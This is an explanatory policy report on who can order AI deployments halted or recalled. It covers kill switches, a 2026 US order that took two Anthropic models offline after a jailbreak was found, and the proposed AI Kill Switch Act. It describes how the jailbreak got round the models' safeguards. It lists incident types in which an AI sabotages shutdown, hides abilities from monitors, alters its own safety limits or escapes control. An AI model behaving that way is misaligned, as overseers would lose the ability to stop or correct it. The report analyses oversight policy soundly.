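# Who Can Order an AI Deployment Reversed, and When

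## What reversing an AI deployment means and who can order it

In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft ran the system and could shut it down on its own. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines 1,213 harmful AI incidents and lists Tay among the roughly one in five that somebody interrupted.

Much of the debate over AI rules concerns what a developer must do before releasing a system. Fewer rules cover ending the use of a system already in service. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven included a binding requirement to stop using a system.

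A reversal ends or undoes the use of a deployed AI system. A halt, the mildest form, stops a running system temporarily or permanently. A rollback restores an earlier version, as when a hospital returns to last year's model because the new one misreads scans. A withdrawal stops further supply of the system. A recall goes further by taking the system back from people already using it or disabling it for them.

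Regulators do not always use these words in the same way. In 2023 the US vehicle safety regulator "recalled" two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, but the recall was a software update sent over the air, and every car stayed on the road, so by the definitions above it was a repair. Refusing to release a new model is not a reversal either, nor is blocking one abusive customer while everyone else keeps their access. A reversal also does not undo what a system has already done, so stopping an AI agent (a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment service) does not take back the messages it has sent or the orders it has placed.

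### Authority and capacity

Reversal authority is the recognised right to order a reversal, and a holder is any person or body that has it. Capacity is the practical means of carrying the order out. Microsoft had both with Tay, but often one party has the authority and another has the capacity.

A company may be able to switch off a model in minutes even when no public body has a clear right to make it do so. In June 2026, the US government used export-control law to force offline two of Anthropic's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), and Anthropic itself switched them off.

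*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a data center, even though this seems to be the one way to stop a deployment without anyone's cooperation. A court order could give them the authority, given time. Cutting grid power still might not shut the data center down, because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that disconnected them from the grid.

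Even the developer of a model may lack the means to stop it. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that licenses a model, retrains it for its own commercial purposes and runs it on rented machines. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the resulting agent. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call whoever has technical control at a given point the "intervention owner". An official who wants a system stopped has to work out who that is and how to reach them.

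### Five questions about any stop

Perez argues that a stop is as much a legal and institutional practice as a device, and breaks it down into four questions. These questions apply to any dangerous machine and become harder to answer as the machine becomes more complicated.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The whole machine, at once and as a rule safely | The whole plant, but in stages, because an abrupt stop is itself dangerous | Parts of the system; stopping one may leave the others running |
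| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
| What evidence suffices? | A hazard in plain view | Readings past limits fixed in advance | Often the regulated firm's own assessment, which the system may be able to corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | That of certified experts and officials | Unsettled: developer, deployer and user each know a part |

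Perez identifies at least six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms may control them. If the provider stops the model from producing anything new, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. If the deployer (the organisation using the agent) cuts off one tool, the agent may try another.

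The questions about evidence and knowledge are also easy to confuse. Suppose a nurse notices that a triage system keeps underrating chest pain. The evidence question is whether those observations are enough to justify a halt. The knowledge question is about standing, meaning whether the hospital, the vendor or the regulator has to consider a nurse's report at all, and a rule can be generous on one question and strict on the other.

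Perez discusses restarts at several points but doesn't make them one of the four questions. They deserve separate treatment, because a holder can answer all four and still not know when the system may run again. Reopening conditions are what somebody must show before a restart. Aviation has a developed practice for setting them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, it set no date for the aircraft's return. Each plane could fly again only after its operator had made the corrections the agency specified. No AI instrument in Perez's survey settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

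A sunset clause makes a power or permission lapse on a set date unless someone renews it, whatever the evidence shows by then. An emergency order can combine a sunset clause with a condition that depends on evidence. For example, it might expire after thirty days, or sooner if the company proves that it has fixed the fault.

### Who can hold the power

Four kinds of holders have the power to order a reversal. National holders are regulators, ministers and courts, along with the state and provincial bodies beneath them. They often act under laws that predate the AI system. In 2023, for instance, California suspended Cruise's driverless taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. It could do so because driverless taxis already needed a permit.

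An international holder would be a body able to order a stop across borders. Such bodies exist mostly in proposals, and none of the three international instruments that Perez surveyed contains a binding requirement to stop. The European Union falls between the national and international categories because the Union holds some powers and national authorities hold others.

Corporate holders are the firms that develop, host or deploy AI systems. They get their authority mainly from ownership and contract, and they also have most of the capacity to reverse a deployment. As Perez points out, public regulators cannot themselves act at the places where an agent can be interrupted, so a government's order depends on a private firm to carry it out.

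The position of popular holders (users, voters and local residents) is the least settled. Customers can stop using a product, and voters can replace the people who regulate it, but neither power is a right to have the product switched off for everyone. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults say that AI development should be paused. Those respondents had no means of ordering a pause, and a pause in development would leave the systems already deployed running.

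### Triggers, judgment and two ways to be wrong

A holder can commit to a decision in advance or make it when the time comes. A pre-committed trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a reversal once met. Chemical plants depend on such triggers. When a sensor reading crosses a preset limit, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a safe state without waiting for approval.

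Discretionary judgment means the holder looks at the facts at the time and decides whether they justify a reversal. Aviation regulators used this kind of judgment to ground the 737 MAX, and some acted sooner than others. China's regulator grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the European regulator on March 12 and the American one on March 13.

A trigger binds whoever holds the power to reverse a deployment, even if they would rather not act. It works only if somebody foresaw the danger and described it well enough to be recognised later. Judgment can deal with surprises, but it leaves room for delay, lobbying and settling scores. Many rules combine triggers with judgment. Perez finds that AI instruments often set a threshold and then let the regulated company decide whether it has crossed that threshold. Such a rule is written as a trigger but largely gives discretion to the company,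 which has the most to lose from a stop.

Either method allows two kinds of error. A missed stop is failing to reverse a deployment when reversal was warranted, and a false alarm is reversing one when it was not. It seems fairest to judge both by what the holder knew or could have found out at the time, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

Measures that reduce unnecessary stops tend to make missed stops more likely, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

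The balance also depends on how much else a stop shuts down. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting an entire data center, where a mistaken order would affect many customers who had nothing to do with the problem. A holder with only broad tools therefore has good reason to wait for stronger evidence, which makes a missed stop more likely.

The two errors are hard to count. Databases of AI harms tend to leave out successful early stops because nothing newsworthy followed. False alarms are hard to prove because nobody can observe what a system would have done if it had stayed on.

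### Sudden failures and slow dependence

The obvious condition for a trigger is an incident, such as a death, a break-in or an AI system escaping its operators' control. This suits sudden failures. When the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, California could identify the date, the vehicle and the company, and there was a permit it could suspend.

Other harms may never produce such an event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their societies through many small changes, even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI system seeks power.

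The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably well off. If AI takes over more of that work because it is cheaper or better, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, as in some oil states now. Problems in one area also spread to others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against limits.

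Each step along this path could be lawful, profitable and even popular, so an incident-based trigger would have nothing to respond to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. In its account, small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some critical event leads to catastrophe. That event would set off an incident-based trigger, but only after the society had lost much of its ability to respond.

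One alternative is to tie the trigger to a measurement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They list the critical thresholds for action as an open research question, along with how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Until someone answers those questions, a threshold written into law would be largely a guess.

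Even with a measured threshold, someone would still have to decide what to reverse. If ten thousand firms have handed their purchasing to AI agents, no single deployment causes the problem, and stopping any one of them changes little. Stopping all of them becomes more expensive each year as the firms lose the staff who used to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The people who can order a reversal may also lose influence. Voters and workers could keep every formal right they have today but achieve less by using them.

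This argument concerns a possible future and rests on premises that critics dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection matters here because reversing a deployment interrupts that progress. If societies keep and use the ability to stop and undo deployments, they could halt the slide that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Kulveit and colleagues accept that intervention is still possible, but doubt that people would notice the problem and coordinate in time.

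Even if the worst outcome is unlikely, incidents should not be the only trigger for reversing a deployment, because dependence can build up without an accident. A permission with a sunset clause would handle this better, because someone would have to decide on a fixed date whether the deployment should continue, even if there had been no accident. Some researchers have proposed building the same principle into hardware, with processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. Perez observes that much then depends on who decides about renewal and what evidence they see. Renewals that officials grant automatically every year would offer no protection.

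### The choice of cases

The nine cases below cover all four kinds of holder, and some of the powers are closer to actual use than others. The June 2026 order against Anthropic comes first because a government forced a reversal without a law written for the purpose. Next are bills before American legislators and the European Union's AI Act, in which governments have tried to set out rules in advance. The cases on company promises, public pressure and treaty proposals then consider whether anyone else could bring about a reversal. The last three cases each apply to more than one kind of holder, and deal with powers that nobody uses, automatic triggers compared with judgment, and abuse. Some of their evidence comes from outside AI, including government shutdowns of the internet, because too few AI systems have been reversed so far to show how such powers work over time.

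## June 2026: the US government forces two Anthropic models offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

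Anthropic had reason to think that the government accepted the release, though the evidence comes from people close to the company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one who said that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they did not object. Another told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it, as reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

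### The order of June 12

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials to warn them that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ on how much chance Anthropic had to act before the order. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to get the company to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's side described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security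 threat", with no further details.

These accounts may be less contradictory than they look. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report of several calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic seems to have known roughly what worried the officials and disagreed about how serious it was, but it may still not have known why they considered it a threat to national security.

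The models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

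Lutnick apparently wanted the models taken offline. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Although the order formally restricted foreigners, it led to the models being withdrawn for everyone, including Americans.

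### The dispute over the danger

In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The jailbreak made this more pressing because officials believed it could expose hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

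Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how serious the finding was. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the bypass had turned up minor weaknesses other public models could also find. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

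Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several older and less capable systems, including some from competitors, could match what Amazon had obtained. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the company also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

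An administration official answered that other models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. The official was describing what the underlying model could do if somebody got past all its safeguards, while Anthropic was describing what people had extracted from Fable 5 so far, so the two claims do not really conflict. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and it expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

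The disagreement is therefore over how much a small breach reveals about the chance of a large one. Anthropic said it had designed several layers of protection on the assumption that some would fail, and that it expected narrow failures in a single layer. Officials treated the failure as a warning about the whole system. Settling this would require test results showing how much harder the next bypass would be, and neither side published any in the first days.

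### What brought the models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend, and they met officials almost daily. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more. The heads of several agencies then gradually gave their approval.

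The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests from ordinary users more often. Anthropic says that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, in which the same testing office rejected Anthropic's first fixes, though a tester could consider safeguards strong in general and still want one gap closed.

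Access returned in stages:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected cybersecurity partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Government allows its return to listed organisations |
| June 30 | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Back for approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

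Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who received it. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and allowed their foreign employees to use the model too. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so it had to wait until its safeguards satisfied the agencies.

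Beyond fixing the bypass, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a share of its computing power. These commitments might reduce future risks, but they are not evidence that Fable 5 was safe to turn back on. It is difficult to tell how much the decision depended on test results and how much on Anthropic's new willingness to cooperate.

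The conditions for lifting the order also seem to have shifted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios around the time of the order that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Sacks said over the same weekend that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Anthropic could work on a fix, but it could do little about the government's defences. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including which criteria he would use to lift the order and who would make that decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

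### Whether using a model is an export

Export control law governs what American companies may send abroad, including technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that a particular export now needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs.

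Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter became public, explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters named particular customers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world.

The law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the military intelligence concern in the models' reported hacking abilities. But the regulation concerns specific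 countries, such as China and Russia, and no earlier order had applied it to every country and every purpose.

The harder legal question is whether anything was exported. The letter relied partly on the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer at its office, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule applies only when the company "releases" the technology to the foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether a chatbot does this. A user receives answers but never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its source code.

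Earlier decisions by the bureau support this doubt. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

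One of Commerce's two possible replies is that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. If difficult extraction does not count there, it is hard to see why it should count for AI models.

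Commerce could also argue that the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. He considered the order's legal framework plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter's text was public. This theory is weakened by the letter's scope, since it restricted the models as a whole and most of their answers have nothing to do with weapons.

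Congress also set a process for using the power over emerging technologies. The four members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps they believed the Act required. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as license applications do.

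On June 23, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order. The American legal technology company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. It argued that the order went beyond the export control statute. It also argued that a model and its answers may count as informational materials, which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from restriction.

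Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore didn't settle whether the order was legal. A future order could also go without a ruling, because an AI company and its customers want their product back quickly and a federal lawsuit takes much longer than nineteen days.

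### What Executive Order 14409 did and did not authorise

On June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The letter did not depend on the order. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

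The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not mention withdrawing a model already in use. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory license or advance approval for new models.

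That last provision only prevents anyone from using that section of the executive order as a source of licensing power. Another section preserves every department's existing legal powers, and Lutnick relied on one of those on June 12. His letter therefore probably did not violate the order's text, though it may have broken with its spirit.

When Amazon called, the agencies were barely a week into their 60 days. There was no official threshold for a dangerous model and no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. Lutnick's decision was entirely discretionary, because nobody had set a trigger for action in advance.

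Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The June jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's account of it is accurate. Companies would use the scale to set their own response, but the proposal doesn't require a government to wait for a high score before acting.

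### The allegation of retaliation

Many observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". It objected to the use of the models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts its business with military contractors.

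Anthropic challenged the designation, which Rozenshtein calls legally dubious, and the case was still in the federal courts when the government issued the June order. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, described the dispute as ongoing. Legion's suit might also have led a judge to examine the reasons for the June order, but it ended too early.

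Some of the evidence supports the suspicion. The government singled out Anthropic, although the company said its competitors' models could do the same things. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security.

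Other facts make revenge less likely. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who according to one source was the first to hear the warning, had earlier helped the White House rebuild contact with Anthropic. The government restored both models within three weeks, and by then it had also asked Anthropic's main rival to hold back a model.

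This evidence makes it unlikely that revenge was the whole explanation, though the old quarrel may have affected how patient officials were on June 12. Because the government had not published a standard, outsiders could not check whether it treated Anthropic like everyone else, and even an honest decision was bound to look suspicious.

### Whether the order was justified

The best argument for the order is its speed. About a day passed between Amazon's call and the withdrawal. A new regulation would have taken far longer, and if the danger was real, each day would have given attackers more time to use the jailbreak. The concern also predated the order. Anthropic itself had warned about the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model and held that model back from wide release.

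Officials could also argue that they had no better tool, since Congress had not passed a law for this purpose. The Harvard essay finds the alternatives no stronger. Commerce could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had scrapped the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts informational materials. Senior officials told Politico that they used export controls only as a last resort, after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

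The government never published the evidence or explained which facts would trigger such an order. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". But a US official told Axios that the government ran its tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. If Amazon's call was the first sign of trouble, officials had less than a day to run them before Lutnick sent the letter.

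The order also went further than it needed to, taking Mythos 5 away from the organisations that used it for defence, including some in allied countries. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government made Anthropic cut off US allies a week after a presidential memorandum had insisted that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which the US military depends. A British member of Parliament said that hospitals and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. French politicians took the episode as proof that Europe needed AI systems that Washington could not shut off.

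The takedown may also do longer-term harm. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies could become less open with the government about their models. A company has a reason not to report a weakness if it expects the report to lead to a takedown.

On the public evidence, the order looks more like a false alarm than a disaster narrowly avoided, though officials may have had intelligence they could not share. The need to act quickly is a strong argument for the order on the first night, but it weakens with each day that follows. Officials could have paused the models for a few days, shown their evidence to Anthropic and a judge in private, and stated what would end the pause.

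### The delay of GPT-5.6 and the claim of licensing in practice

Two weeks after the order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, which delayed the model's wider release but did not reverse a deployment. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

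OpenAI agreed and gave a preview to about 20 companies on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). He told the public that this was bad news, because OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Commerce Department's testing office examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration then cleared a wide release, which followed on July 9.

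OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues that a request means something different once the government has shown what it can do to a company that refuses. In its view, the United States now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models that Congress never created. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reached a similar conclusion within days of the June order, calling it arbitrary licensing after release.

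Officials' statements support this reading. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. An administration official said in June that any future model at the level of Mythos would need to go through the government. When a member of Congress questioned in July whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

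The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that it includes cybersecurity tests that measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. Officials showed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who counted as a trusted partner. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

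At launch, the framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The June order would not have worked on such a model in any case, because Anthropic could comply only by switching off a service it ran itself.

Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused. OpenAI did not refuse, and Anthropic's experience suggests that refusing would be expensive. "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description for the most capable models that companies run on their own servers. But this licensing is fragile, because it rests on a reading of export law that no judge has endorsed. A company might defeat it in court if it were willing to keep its model offline for months during the case.

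Under a formal license, companies would at least have a published standard to meet and could challenge a refusal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It counts the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced after the June order, among the first attempts to write such a power into law.

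## Bills that would let governments order an AI shutdown

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill written for such cases. H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that deals with threats to computer networks.

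### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. In *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a lawyer at the firm Reed Smith told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure businesses that merely use AI.

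The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, and a new model may not have any. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would not cover a model in its first calendar year on the market, however powerful it was. If a company's whole family of models counts as one system, revenue from earlier models would count, and the bill could cover a new model as soon as it came out. The wording seems to allow either reading. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so it could settle the question by rule.

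CISA would also have 90 days to write the rule on shutdown capability. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or rolling customers back to an earlier version, but it would not have to require them.

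A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, which is a long time if the Secretary is supposed to act in an emergency. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, a 2025 bill, describes a 24-hour deadline for incidents that present an imminent threat.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

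- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

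None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave in a controlled setting) or other structured testing.

The bill's emergency power requires an incident that has already happened, but some supporters describe a wider power. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only to describe the graduated measures that CISA must consider when it writes the capability rule.

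Even with this limit, the Secretary could sometimes act before a model hurt anyone, because three of the four kinds of incident require no damage. For example, the Secretary could act if a company caught its model hiding an ability from the monitoring software. But the Secretary could not act against a model that had behaved well so far, even if tests showed that it could help someone build a weapon.

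An incident allows the Secretary to issue an order but does not require one, so it is also not a pre-committed trigger. The Secretary could see a clear case of sabotage and do nothing. The bill sets a condition in advance but leaves the decision to the Secretary's judgment, so the condition only guards against false alarms.

### The order, the appeal and the missing end date

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto it. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would check compliance through an audit or inspection, and the Secretary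 would report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply. If no reply comes, the request is refused, so a company might wait a week and get no explanation. It could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order within 60 days after it is issued, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Customers would hear about the order but could not use either route, although Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, was a customer.

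Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the capability or reporting rules, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. CISA would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing either fine. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine could ruin it. A much larger company might be able to pay for weeks while it fought the order in court.

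The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a shutdown order and no conditions for restoring the system. An order would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. CISA's audit would confirm that the system was off, but the bill doesn't require anyone to examine whether it had become safe to turn back on. The 48-hour deadline to petition makes this worse. Anthropic needed more than two weeks in June to satisfy the government's testers. A company that fixed its model on the tenth day would have missed the deadline and would have to negotiate informally, as Anthropic did.

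Perez found the same gap in other AI instruments, but a short amendment could close it here. It could make orders expire after, say, 30 days unless the Secretary renewed them and gave reasons, and it could let companies petition whenever they had new evidence.

### How the definitions fit the events of June and July 2026

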